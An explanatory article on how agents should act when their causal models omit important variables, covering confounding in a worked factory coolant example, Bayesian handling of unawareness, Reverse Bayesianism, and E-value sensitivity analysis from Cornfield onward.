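# Acting safely when an agent's causal model is missing important variables

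## What it means for a causal model to lack a variable

A causal model consists of variables and rules for how each variable's value depends on its direct causes. An agent, such as a robot, a piece of control software or a planning department, can use the model to predict the result of each available action and choose the one that best meets its goal. These predictions use only the variables in the model. If an important variable is missing, the model can fit every past observation and still lead the agent to choose a harmful action.

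Researchers in several fields have studied how an agent should act when its model lacks important variables. Some philosophers and economists try to extend probability to possibilities that nobody has thought of. Statisticians ask how strong a missing variable would have to be to overturn a finding, or calculate the range of effects consistent with the data. Policy analysts test plans against many models at once, and some engineers look for the plan that tolerates the largest error. Some AI researchers want the agent to assume the worst and hand difficult decisions to a person. These researchers disagree about whether an agent can detect that a variable is missing, how much to allow for it, and whether so much caution leads to inaction.

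### Causal models and interventions

Take a factory that runs its machines at one of two coolant settings, old and new. Three variables matter: whether the machine is worn, which setting the operator chooses, and whether the run ends in a failure. Wear makes failure more likely, and the setting affects failure too. The operators can hear when a machine is worn and tend to keep it on the old setting, so wear also affects the choice. Drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the model is:

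wear → setting, wear → failure, setting → failure

The arrows may not form a loop. Each variable comes with a table of probabilities given its direct causes, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination:

P(wear, setting, failure) = P(wear) × P(setting | wear) × P(failure | setting, wear)

An intervention, written do(setting = new), sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the standard rule for calculating the result: delete the table for the variable that someone sets, and keep all the others. Here the operators' habit, P(setting | wear), drops out. Compare what follows from observing the new setting with what follows from imposing it:

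- P(failure | new) = sum over wear of P(wear | new) × P(failure | new, wear)
- P(failure | do(new)) = sum over wear of P(wear) × P(failure | new, wear)

The two lines differ only in the weight on wear. Finding a machine on the new setting is evidence that it is unworn, but switching a machine to that setting doesn't change its wear. The same shift causes the bias studied in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), where agents learn from logs of other people's decisions. Conditioning on the logged action changes the distribution of the variables missing from the log.

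*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts questions about a system into seeing, doing and imagining. "How often do machines on the new setting fail?" is about seeing. "How often would machines fail if we put them on the new setting?" is about doing. "Would this run have failed on the other setting?" is about imagining. We can use a log of past runs to answer questions about seeing, but a planner needs answers to questions about doing.

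### Why agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that, under certain conditions, an agent needs a causal model, though many AI systems perform well without being given one. Their agent makes a single decision to maximise its utility, a number that measures how well its goal is met. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The environment then shifts when someone fixes a variable, moves its value up or down, or makes one of several such changes at random. The agent learns which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.

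If the agent chooses optimally under all such shifts, then in almost all environments its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. If the agent has small regret instead of none, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an accurate enough causal model can find low-regret policies under these shifts.

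The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a small case. The agent must guess whether a variable A is 0 or 1, and earns 1 for a correct guess. A depends on another variable, B. When B is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, but an observer does not know this figure. The observer tells the agent about a mixed shift: with probability q someone will set B to 0, and otherwise someone will set A itself to 1. Guessing 0 then earns 0.7q on average, and guessing 1 earns 0.3q + (1 − q). The two are equal at q = 5/7. The observer varies q to find where the agent's guess changes, then uses that value to calculate the 0.7. Repeating this with B set to 1 gives a different probability, 0.1, which shows that B is a cause of A.

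Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that do not affect utility by changing the environment. Medical classification is such a decision, but most of a robot's actions are not. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. Its example is a robot in an industrial plant that moves about, handles tools and transforms products.

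Both results take the list of variables as given. Richens and Everitt assume that the environment consists of a causally sufficient set of variables, meaning one that includes every common cause of its members. The agent need not observe them all, but it must respond well to shifts in all of them. They do not consider shifts that change the set of variables itself. The worked proof in an earlier version of *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) starts from a known set of variables and a known utility function. In their workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan also assume that all the variables are known and that all common causes are included, and they cover only agents that act optimally.

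*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) relaxes a different assumption, that the agent learns which shift has occurred. If two environments look alike at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them. Even here, the only hidden variable is which of the listed environments the agent is in.

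The theorem implies that an agent whose choices ignore a variable that matters to its goal will, with rare exceptions, do worse than it could under some shift in that variable. But the theorem doesn't help find the missing variable, because the observer has to list all the variables before asking the agent anything.

### Four things a missing variable can be

The harm a missing variable does depends on where it belongs in the graph.

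The missing variable may be a common cause of the action and the outcome, as wear is, and leaving it out then distorts the estimated effect of the action. Statisticians call such a variable an unmeasured confounder when the data do not contain it. This usually happens because whoever made the past decisions knew something that was not logged. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) traces the problem to a mismatch in sensors. Researchers generally assume that the system that produced the logged decisions had the same sensors as the agent learning from them. If that system had better sensors, the agent can learn a biased policy.

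The missing variable may be an overlooked consequence of the action. Suppose the new coolant setting throws off a mist that slowly corrodes the machine next door. The estimate of failures on the first machine could be exactly right and still leave out this damage, because it occurs on a machine the model does not cover or after the log has ended. Some consequences can be omitted safely. If the setting works by changing the temperature of the cutting tool, the logged failure rates already include that effect, and the model can leave temperature out as long as the mechanism stays the same.

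The missing variable may be a condition that never varied in the data. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an agent that controls a farm's irrigation. On two consecutive days in the rainy season, when rain has already saturated the soil, irrigation and soil moisture appear to be independent. In the dry season, irrigation directly raises soil moisture. A model built from the rainy days is accurate for rainy days, but the agent could not learn the dry-season effect from those data. Similarly, if every logged run in the factory came from the winter months, the estimates would fail once the weather turned hot.

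Finally, the missing variable may be something the agent's goal should have counted. Suppose the factory tells its agent to minimise failures and says nothing about the operators' exposure to coolant mist. Training the agent harder on that goal will not add the missing variable. Richens and Everitt's reconstruction recovers only the causes of the utility, and the algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper ignores variables that do not affect the utility. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions. They discuss systems such as the game-playing program MuZero, which predict only what planning towards the task requires. Two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable the agent needs to choose safely.

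One variable can have several of these roles. The mist is an overlooked consequence and, if it harms the operators, also something the goal should have included. The distinction still matters because different roles need different remedies. Better statistics may help with wear, but they will not help with an exposure that nobody asked the agent to avoid.

### Variables known to be missing and variables nobody has thought of

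The factory's engineers may know that wear matters and that the log has no column for it. They can then draw wear in the graph, mark it as unrecorded, and reason about it, for example by asking how common worn machines are or how much more often they fail. The engineers are unsure of the value of wear, which is an ordinary kind of uncertainty.

An agent that has never conceived of wear, by contrast, has no place for the variable in its graph and no list of values over which to spread a probability. This is called unawareness, and it causes difficulties for probability theory, which normally starts from a complete list of possibilities. An agent that suspects something is missing without knowing what falls between these two cases. It can still reason about the unnamed variable, for instance by asking how strongly it could influence the outcome.

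Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish the full set of mechanisms in the environment from the simpler causal diagram that the agent holds. They observe that current work mostly leaves the relation between the two implicit and assumes that they match. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that agents acting in the everyday world cannot count on such a match, because that world is open-ended and keeps producing things for which the agent has no model. They point to Ibeling and Icard's formal work on causal reasoning with an unknown number of variables as a start.

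The agent's log has the same two columns, setting and outcome, whether the engineers forgot to record wear, decided it was too expensive to measure, or never thought of it. How the agent might notice that a third column is missing is a separate problem.

### The coolant example

The factory has logged 1,000 runs. The full facts, including the wear that nobody recorded, are these:

| Setting | Machines | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
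|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Unworn | 360 | 24 | 1/15 (6.7%) |
| New | Worn | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| New | All | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Old | Unworn | 240 | 12 | 5% |
| Old | Worn | 360 | 108 | 30% |
| Old | All | 600 | 120 | 20% |

The agent sees only the two rows marked "All", where the new setting appears to halve the failure rate, from 20% of runs to 10%. But within each group of machines, the new setting raises the failure rate by a third, from 5% to 6.7% on unworn machines and from 30% to 40% on worn ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because the operators used the new setting on 60% of the runs with unworn machines but only 10% of the runs with worn ones.

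The rule for interventions gives the result the factory would get if it applied one setting to every machine. The rule weights each group by its share of all 1,000 runs, of which 600 were on unworn machines and 400 on worn machines.

- P(failure | do(new)) = 0.6 × 1/15 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20
- P(failure | do(old)) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

The right answer is to use the old setting, which fails in 15% of runs, and not the new one, which fails in 20%.

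Could the agent discover this by checking its model against the log more carefully? Call the model without wear the naive model. It has one arrow, from setting to failure, and three numbers: the new setting occurs in 40% of runs, and the failure rates are 10% and 20%. It gives these probabilities for the four things a log entry can show:

- new setting, failure: 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04
- new setting, no failure: 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36
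- old setting, failure: 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12
- old setting, no failure: 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48

The true model gives the same four numbers. For a failure on the new setting, add the unworn and worn cases: 0.6 × 0.6 × 1/15 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.024 + 0.016 = 0.04. The other three also match. Any log with only these two columns is therefore equally probable under both models. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) explain in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that the effect of an intervention is not in general recoverable from such data, however much there is and however flexible the model. Lange and Kording conclude that telling the models apart takes either expert knowledge of which causal models are plausible or a different sort of data, such as experimental results. If the factory chose settings by coin toss, the operators' habit would no longer link setting to wear,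 and the rates of 20% and 15% would appear in the log.

The fact that these models fit the log equally well is not a reason for caution either, because models with other hidden variables would fit it just as well and predict that the new setting is even safer than it looks.

### Why an optimiser suffers more than a predictor

The naive model forecasts well. Suppose the factory uses it only to predict how many of the next 1,000 runs will fail, and the operators carry on as before. It predicts 40 failures on the new setting and 120 on the old, 160 in total, and these predictions are correct on average.

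Now suppose an agent uses the same model, whose forecasts were correct, to choose the settings. It puts every machine on the new setting and expects 100 failures in 1,000 runs, but there are 200. That is worse than the 160 failures the factory would have had if the agent had left the operators alone, or the 150 it would have had with the old setting throughout.

This is partly because the forecasts depended on the operators' habit of not using the new setting on worn machines. That habit kept the setting's failure rate low, and the agent's decision ended the habit. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a related danger in medicine, where a model can be accurate and still do harm.

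The other part is selection. The naive model makes the new setting look 10 percentage points better than it is and the old one 5 points worse. A forecaster's errors may partly cancel, but an optimiser picks the action with the best predicted result, which may rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose several actions are equally good, and the model overrates or underrates each by one point, independently and with equal chance. The expected error averaged over all the actions is zero, but for the top-rated action it is half a point when there are two actions and almost a full point when there are ten. The more actions the optimiser compares, the more likely it is to pick one that falls short of its prediction. Wang and colleagues list this among the reasons why accurate prediction does not by itself make a model safe to plan with.

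Rezende and colleagues built a toy example that shows both effects. An agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability, and can hug it or run away. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, and running away earns nothing. In the past the agent could see which bear it had met, so it mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. Its planning model includes only the actions and the rewards. Hugs nearly always went well in that data, so the model estimates the value of visiting the forest and hugging at close to 1. The agent therefore chooses the forest over staying at home for a certain 0.6. On average, the trip is worth 0.5 at best, if the agent looks at the bear before deciding, and 0.25 if it follows its plan and hugs whichever bear it meets.

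## Giving the missing variable a probability

The agent in the coolant example went wrong because it planned with a single model and treated it as certain. A Bayesian agent keeps several models, some with hidden variables, and gives each one a probability. It then maximises expected utility by averaging how well each action would do under the different models, weighted by their probabilities, and picking the action with the best average. On this view, a missing variable is just another source of uncertainty, so the agent needs no special rule to handle it.

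### A prior over causal models

The probability an agent gives a model before seeing any data is its prior. When data arrive, the agent multiplies each prior by the probability of those data under the model, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. The predicted effect of an action is then an average over models:

P(failure | do(action)) = sum over models of P(model | log) × P(failure | do(action), model)

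Suppose the coolant agent considers the naive model, with failure rates of 10% for the new setting and 20% for the old, and the true model, which includes wear and gives 20% and 15%. If p is the probability of the wear model, the averages are:

- P(failure | do(new)) = 0.10 × (1 − p) + 0.20 × p = 0.10 + 0.10p
- P(failure | do(old)) = 0.20 × (1 − p) + 0.15 × p = 0.20 − 0.05p

The new setting has the lower failure rate whenever p is below 2/3. An agent that thinks the two models equally likely expects 15% failures with the new setting and 17.5% with the old, so it wrongly chooses the new one. The threshold is above one half because rejecting the new setting when the naive model is right causes 10 extra failures in 100 runs, while adopting it when the wear model is right causes only 5.

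This method has the advantage of always giving an answer, and it makes clear what would justify caution. Anyone who wants the factory to keep the old setting has to argue that the wear model is more than 2/3 likely, or that some failures matter more than others. The same calculation gives the value of an experiment. At p = 1/2, an agent that knew which model was right would average 12.5% failures instead of 15%, so a trial that settled the question would prevent, on average, 25 failures in every 1,000 runs. A consistency argument, known as a Dutch book argument, also supports the method. If an agent plans to update its probabilities in some other way, a bookmaker can offer it a series of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

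However, the log cannot change p. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. These two models fit the log equally well, so that ratio is 1. If one engineer starts with p = 0.6 and another with p = 0.7, they will recommend different settings from the same log for as long as the operators keep their habit.

The answer also depends on which models the agent lists. Suppose the operators had been giving the new setting the hardest jobs. A model with job difficulty as its hidden variable can match the log exactly with true failure rates of 5% for the new setting and 25% for the old. If the agent gives this model a probability of 20%, it will estimate that the new setting is at least as good as the old one, however it divides the other 80% between the naive model and the wear model. An engineer who lists only hidden dangers will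 get a more cautious answer than one who also lists hidden advantages.

### Possibilities missing from the list

In all these sums somebody has already thought of wear. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, separate possibilities that a person has imagined and dismissed from those the person has never imagined. Their example is American roulette, which has a 00 pocket that the European game lacks. One player knows both games but wrongly believes that this wheel is European, and so rules out 00. Another has only ever heard of the European game. Neither will bet on 00, but only the first could correct the mistake by giving 00 a small probability. (If 00 then comes up, Bayes' rule cannot help either player, since it cannot raise a probability from zero.)

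Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call the second player's condition limited awareness. On their account, an agent is aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in a decision now, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An engineer who has never heard of tool wear is therefore unaware of it, and so is one who knows all about it but has not thought of it today.

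One response is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to the list. In the coolant example, let c be the probability of something else, and let the naive model have the rest. Let g be the number of extra failures per 100 runs, or equivalent harm of other kinds, that the new setting would cause compared with the old if something else were true. The new setting has an expected advantage of 10 × (1 − c) and an expected disadvantage of c × g. The agent should therefore keep the old setting if g is greater than 10 × (1 − c) / c:

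| Probability of something else | Extra harm needed to justify the old setting (failures per 100 runs) |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 90 |
| 25% | more than 30 |
| 50% | more than 10 |
| 67% | more than 5 |

The last row repeats the threshold for the wear model, since wear makes the new setting worse by 5 failures in 100. The agent could calculate that 5 from the wear model, but it has no model for "something else", so it has to get both c and g from elsewhere.

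Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering every other way the world might be makes sense. To define "everything else", the agent would need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones it can name, and it doesn't have one. An observer who knows more could define the catch-all, but that wouldn't help the agent. Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest version, the subjective catch-all, which stands for whatever the agent suspects it has left out and might later be able to describe. It resembles the vague possibilities that people reason about every day, such as "some unusual road incident" when deciding whether to cycle to work.

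Their main case is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might think going ahead is better under every outcome she can name and still decline, because she expects the unnamed outcomes to be bad enough. Steele and Stefánsson point out that this is consistent with maximising expected utility, and that an observer could work out from her choices how bad she takes the catch-all to be. Similarly, a factory that gives "something else" a probability of 10% and keeps the old setting is acting as if the unknown harm exceeded 90 failures in 100 runs. This reasoning infers the harm from a choice already made. It can show a factory what its caution implies, and perhaps that the caution is excessive, but a factory that has not yet decided still needs an estimate of the unknown harm.

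### What to do when a new possibility comes to light

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways an agent can become aware of something new. In refinement, the agent splits possibilities it already had. Learning about wear is a refinement because it divides "new setting, failure" into a case with a worn machine and a case with an unworn one. In expansion, the agent adds a possibility incompatible with all the earlier ones. If the engineers believed that every failure came from a broken tool or a power cut, discovering that seals can corrode would be an expansion.

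Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover either case, since it only moves probability around within a fixed list. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule to fill the gap, which they named Reverse Bayesianism. For any two incompatible possibilities A and B that the agent already had, each with a probability above zero, the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) before = P(A) / P(B) after

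When an agent rules out a possibility in the ordinary way, the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining ones do not change. The proposed rule also keeps the existing ratios fixed when a possibility is added. If the engineers had put 60% on broken tools and 40% on power cuts, and now give corroded seals 20%, the old figures shrink to 48% and 32%, still in the ratio 3 to 2. This seems reasonable, since learning about seals gives no reason to favour tools over power cuts. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the seals should get.

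Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to how likely the old ones are compared with each other. In one of their examples, your partner tells you she is working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You have seen nothing new, but an affair should now seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

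They also use an example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realise that some coins of this type show Stonehenge instead. The coin is still fair, so heads and tails stay at 0.5, but tails now divides into, say, 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge. The ratio of heads to lion changes from 1:1 to 5:4. Reverse Bayesianism would require heads to stay equal to both tails and lion, which leaves a probability of zero for Stonehenge.

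Steele and Stefánsson use this example against a weaker rule, which keeps the old probabilities only on the assumption that the possibilities are those the agent used to consider. Here that means assuming the coin lands either heads or lion. On that assumption, the weaker rule would still give the lion a probability of 0.5, but under the new figures it is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

A missing confounder, like the surprise party, causes trouble by offering another explanation of evidence the agent already has. Say the agent is 90% confident that the new setting is safer and 10% confident that the old one is. Then someone suggests that the operators may have been choosing settings according to wear, and the agent gives this a probability of one half. If the suggestion is right, the agent thinks the old setting is 80% likely to be safer. Otherwise, it keeps its earlier 10%. The probability that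 the old setting is safer rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. With no new runs in the log, the odds in favor of the new setting have fallen from 9 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1.

A defender of Reverse Bayesianism could say that in such cases the agent first becomes aware of the new possibility, with all ratios fixed, and then revises its beliefs in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing prompts the second step, so separating it is an artificial way to save the rule. Even if the defender is right, the ratios in the coolant example would change only in the second step, which the rule doesn't cover. Steele and Stefánsson allow that Reverse Bayesianism may hold in the restricted models its supporters designed it for, and that the ratios stay fixed when a new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. But a confounder of setting and failure is usually relevant to a comparison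 of the settings.

### Learning from past surprises

An agent can't list the variables it has never thought of, but it may know how often such variables have surprised it before. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that novelty and complexity are signs of a possible surprise, and that an agent learns to recognise both from experience.

They also propose a rule, Awareness Reflection, for an agent that expects to become more aware. If nothing changes except its awareness, its present probability for any claim should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. In their example, you give sunshine 0.4, cloud 0.4 and some unnamed kind of weather 0.2. You expect that once you can name the third kind, you will give sunshine and cloud either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal chance. Each averages 0.4, so you satisfy the rule. But you violate Reverse Bayesianism, because you are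 certain that the ratio between the two will change. They support the rule with a Dutch book argument, which applies only if the agent can say what its later probabilities might be.

Under this rule, if the factory expects that learning the hidden variables will raise its estimated failure rate from 10% to 14% on average, it should plan with 14% now. But the rule only makes the present estimate match the expected future one, so the factory still has to work out that figure by other means.

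The economists Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, use an agent's past discoveries as evidence that it is still unaware of something. They prove that an agent in a standard logical model of belief can never believe that it is unaware of something, because it can consider only propositions it is aware of. They then add a form of induction that lets an agent treat a claim as supported if it believes the claim was once true and does not believe it was ever false. After the agent's first discovery, the claim "there are possibilities I am unaware of" always meets this condition, because the agent can never know that its list of possibilities was complete.

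This bar is very low, so an agent that has been surprised once gets the same warning about every later decision, whether it is changing a coolant or a light bulb. Grant and Quiggin propose switching the warning off by having the agent treat its list as complete when the rest of the decision is simple enough. They set a threshold for simplicity but don't specify its value.

Their companion paper, *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012), states explicitly that this kind of induction gives an agent only heuristics, not well-defined probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson are more hopeful. They think a policymaker can judge the catch-all by what she already knows, for example that the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have tended to be harmful. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that unawareness can leave an agent with no guidance.

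The factory's own records may provide a usable estimate. Suppose it has changed settings 20 times based on its logs, and in 5 of those cases a variable nobody had considered made the change a mistake. That suggests a probability of about 25% for "something else". The estimate is rough because it depends on which past changes count as similar and leaves out surprises that nobody noticed, such as slow damage to the machine next door. But if the surprises are about as harmful as wear, the agent's choice depends only on whether the probability is above or below 2/3, so any estimate between 10% and 50% leads to the same choice.

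The size of the harm is much harder to estimate. At a 25% chance of a surprise, the old setting is better only if the average surprise does more harm than 30 failures in 100 runs. If each of the five past surprises did as much harm as 5 failures, the new setting is clearly better. If four did that much harm and the fifth wrecked a machine, which was as bad as 200 failures, the average is 44 and the old setting is better. This one case in 20 changes the answer, so a factory that by chance had not yet wrecked a machine would choose the new setting. An agent can therefore use its record to estimate how often surprises happen, if it has made many similar decisions and checked how they turned out, but the record is little help in estimating how bad the next one might be.

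Grant and Quiggin's rules of thumb partly avoid this problem. If the agent has a secure option, meaning one whose consequences it understands well, their strict rule excludes any plan open to unpleasant surprises. They consider this rule too strict. It even forbids paying for a study, because the study might reveal a danger and the money would then be wasted. Their modified rule permits a risky plan if the agent can add a fallback that keeps the maximum loss smaller than the gain expected if no surprise occurs. They prove that the modified rule does better on average than the strict one if an unpleasant surprise is less likely than not.

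Suppose the factory treats the old setting as a safe fallback and considers a trial of the new one, which would involve a loss equivalent to 20 failures. If there is no surprise, the naive model is right and the new setting prevents 100 failures over the next 1,000 runs, or 80 after subtracting the loss from the trial. If there is a surprise, the factory returns to the old setting and has lost 20. The trial is worthwhile if the probability of a surprise is below 80%, and the factory's record of 5 in 20 is well under that. A rough frequency is enough because the fallback limits the harm from a surprise to a known amount. But this works only if the trial reveals the surprise before it does lasting damage. A coin-toss trial that counts failures would reveal the effect of wear, but not the slow damage from coolant mist.

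## Asking how strong a missing variable would have to be: E-values

A Bayesian agent needs a probability for the missing variable, which it cannot get from the log. Many statisticians start instead by using the log to calculate how strong a hidden variable would have to be to account for the whole apparent benefit of an action. The agent, or a person who knows the machines, can then judge whether a variable that strong is likely. The method deals only with unmeasured confounders, such as wear.

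### Cornfield's argument about smoking

In the 1950s Hammond and Horn followed 187,783 men for 44 months and found that lung cancer was 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not be the cause, because a gene could make people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how strong such a gene would have to be to explain the difference without smoking being a cause.

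Suppose that smoking has no effect, that a share p1 of smokers and p0 of non-smokers carry the gene, and that carriers get lung cancer k times as often as other people. The ratio between the two groups' cancer rates is then:

(1 + (k − 1) × p1) / (1 + (k − 1) × p0)

This is always less than p1/p0, because adding 1 to the top and bottom of a fraction larger than 1 brings it closer to 1. The gene must therefore be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers to produce a ratio of 10.73. Each group's cancer rate is also an average of the rates for carriers and non-carriers, so k must be at least 10.73 too. These requirements are the Cornfield conditions, although the second comes from later work by Schlesselman. Leppälä (2023) writes in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* that the 1959 paper dealt Fisher's hypothesis a "deathblow".

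### The bounding factor and the E-value

The Cornfield conditions set a separate minimum for each link, but a hidden variable needs both links at once. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined them. They describe a hidden variable by two strengths:

- RR1 compares how common a value of the hidden variable is under one action and under the other. It is the largest such ratio for any value.
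- RR2 compares the outcome rates at two values of the hidden variable when the action is the same. It is the largest such ratio for any pair of values.

The hidden variable can inflate the observed ratio by at most the bounding factor, B:

B = RR1 × RR2 / (RR1 + RR2 − 1)

The limit B can be derived from the formula for Fisher's gene. If p1/p0 stays fixed at RR1, the fraction is largest when both shares are as large as possible, so that every smoker and a share 1/RR1 of non-smokers carry the gene. Putting p1 = 1, p0 = 1/RR1 and k = RR2 into the fraction gives B. Ding and VanderWeele proved that the same limit holds for a hidden variable with any number of values, for several hidden variables together, and for variables whose effect depends on the action. Dividing the observed ratio by B gives a lower limit for the true ratio.

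A gene that only just met both Cornfield conditions, with strengths of 10.73, would have a bounding factor of 5.63. That leaves a true ratio of at least 10.73 / 5.63 = 1.91, so smoking would still nearly double the rate of lung cancer. The gene can't explain the whole observed ratio because, even in the worst case, about 9% of non-smokers carry it, which raises the non-smokers' cancer rate too.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced the two strengths to one number. The E-value is the strength that RR1 and RR2 must both reach, if they are equal, to account for the whole observed ratio, RR. Setting both strengths to E and the bounding factor to RR gives:

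- E² / (2E − 1) = RR
- E² − 2 × RR × E + RR = 0
- E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The quadratic's second solution is below 1, so it cannot be a strength. For smoking, the E-value is 10.73 + √(10.73 × 9.73) = 20.95. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance but not for confounding, runs from 8.02 to 14.36. VanderWeele and Ding recommend a second E-value for the end of the interval nearer to 1. Here that end is 8.02, and its E-value is 15.52. If the interval includes 1, the second E-value is 1, since chance alone could account for the finding.

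### The E-value of the coolant log

In the factory's log, 20% of runs failed on the old setting and 10% on the new one, a ratio of 2, which gives an E-value of 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.43 to 2.80, and the E-value for the lower limit is about 2.2. A longer log with the same failure rates would narrow the interval and bring the lower limit's E-value closer to 3.41, but never above it.

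A hidden variable with one strength below 3.41 can still account for the ratio if its other strength is high enough:

| Ratio between how common the hidden condition is on the old and new settings | Smallest effect on failures that could account for the ratio of 2 |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 4 times |
| 3.41 times | 3.41 times |
| 4 times | 3 times |
| 6 times | 2.5 times |

Wear is well above the threshold. Worn machines made up 60% of the runs on the old setting and 10% of those on the new one, so RR1 is 6. They also fail six times as often as unworn machines on either setting, so RR2 is 6. The bounding factor is 36 / 11 = 3.27, and dividing the observed risk ratio of 2 by it gives 0.61. A variable as strong as wear could therefore reverse the finding, with the old setting's true failure rate as low as 61% of the new one's.

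The finding does reverse, though by somewhat less. The true rates are 15% and 20%, a ratio of 0.75. The formula for the gene gives the exact figure, because it uses the actual shares of worn machines: (1 + 5 × 0.6) / (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 2.67, and 2 / 2.67 = 0.75. The agent can calculate the 3.41 but not this figure, because its log has no column for wear.

### Objections and replies

An E-value gives no information about whether a variable of that strength exists. MacLehose, Poole, Greenland and others made this point in 2021, and *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) quotes their criticisms. For unsuspected confounders, they call the calculation "unwarranted paranoia", because the late discovery of such a confounder has not completely overturned plausible findings in epidemiology. For known but unmeasured confounders, they object that the calculation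 ignores everything researchers know.

The method's defenders agree that an E-value means little without context. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, consider an E-value of 2 potentially stronger evidence when the outcome is death from any cause than when it is suicide, because some known risk factors multiply the risk of suicide by 5 or even 10. VanderWeele titled his 2022 defence *Are Greenland, Ioannidis and Poole opposed to the Cornfield conditions?* This is a fair question, because the Cornfield conditions are special cases of the bounding factor, with one strength set to infinity, so anyone who accepts Cornfield's answer to Fisher accepts the reasoning behind E-values. But Cornfield's answer also relied on a judgement that so strong a gene was implausible, which is easier to make when the E-value is 20.95 than when it is 3.41.

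Critics also object that the calculation assumes the worst possible prevalence. Suppose wear kept both its strengths of 6 but was rare, affecting 6% of runs on the old setting and 1% on the new one. It would inflate the ratio by only (1 + 5 × 0.06) / (1 + 5 × 0.01) = 1.24. The true ratio would be about 1.6, and the new setting really would be safer. VanderWeele and colleagues accept this and suggest avoiding E-values when the confounder is known to be rare. The formula with p1 and p0 is better in that case, but it requires an idea of how common the variable is, which an agent can't have if it has never conceived of the variable.

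Ding and VanderWeele wrote that the bounds are sharp, meaning that some possible hidden variable would produce exactly the limiting value. Sjölander (2020), in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, found exceptions. In one, 90% of people are exposed, and the outcome occurs in 99% of them and in 90% of the unexposed, a ratio of 1.1. With both strengths at 10, the bounding factor allows a true ratio as low as 0.21. But exposed people who had the outcome make up 89.1% of the population, so at least that share would have it if everyone were exposed. Unexposed people who did not have the outcome make up 1%, so at most 99% would have it if no one were exposed. The true ratio therefore cannot be below 0.891 / 0.99 = 0.9, whatever the hidden variable.

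Sjölander also proved that this flaw does not affect the E-value itself, because a hidden variable whose strengths both equal the E-value can always bring the ratio down to exactly 1. For other strengths, *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Any Contrast Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2024) gives sharp replacement bounds.

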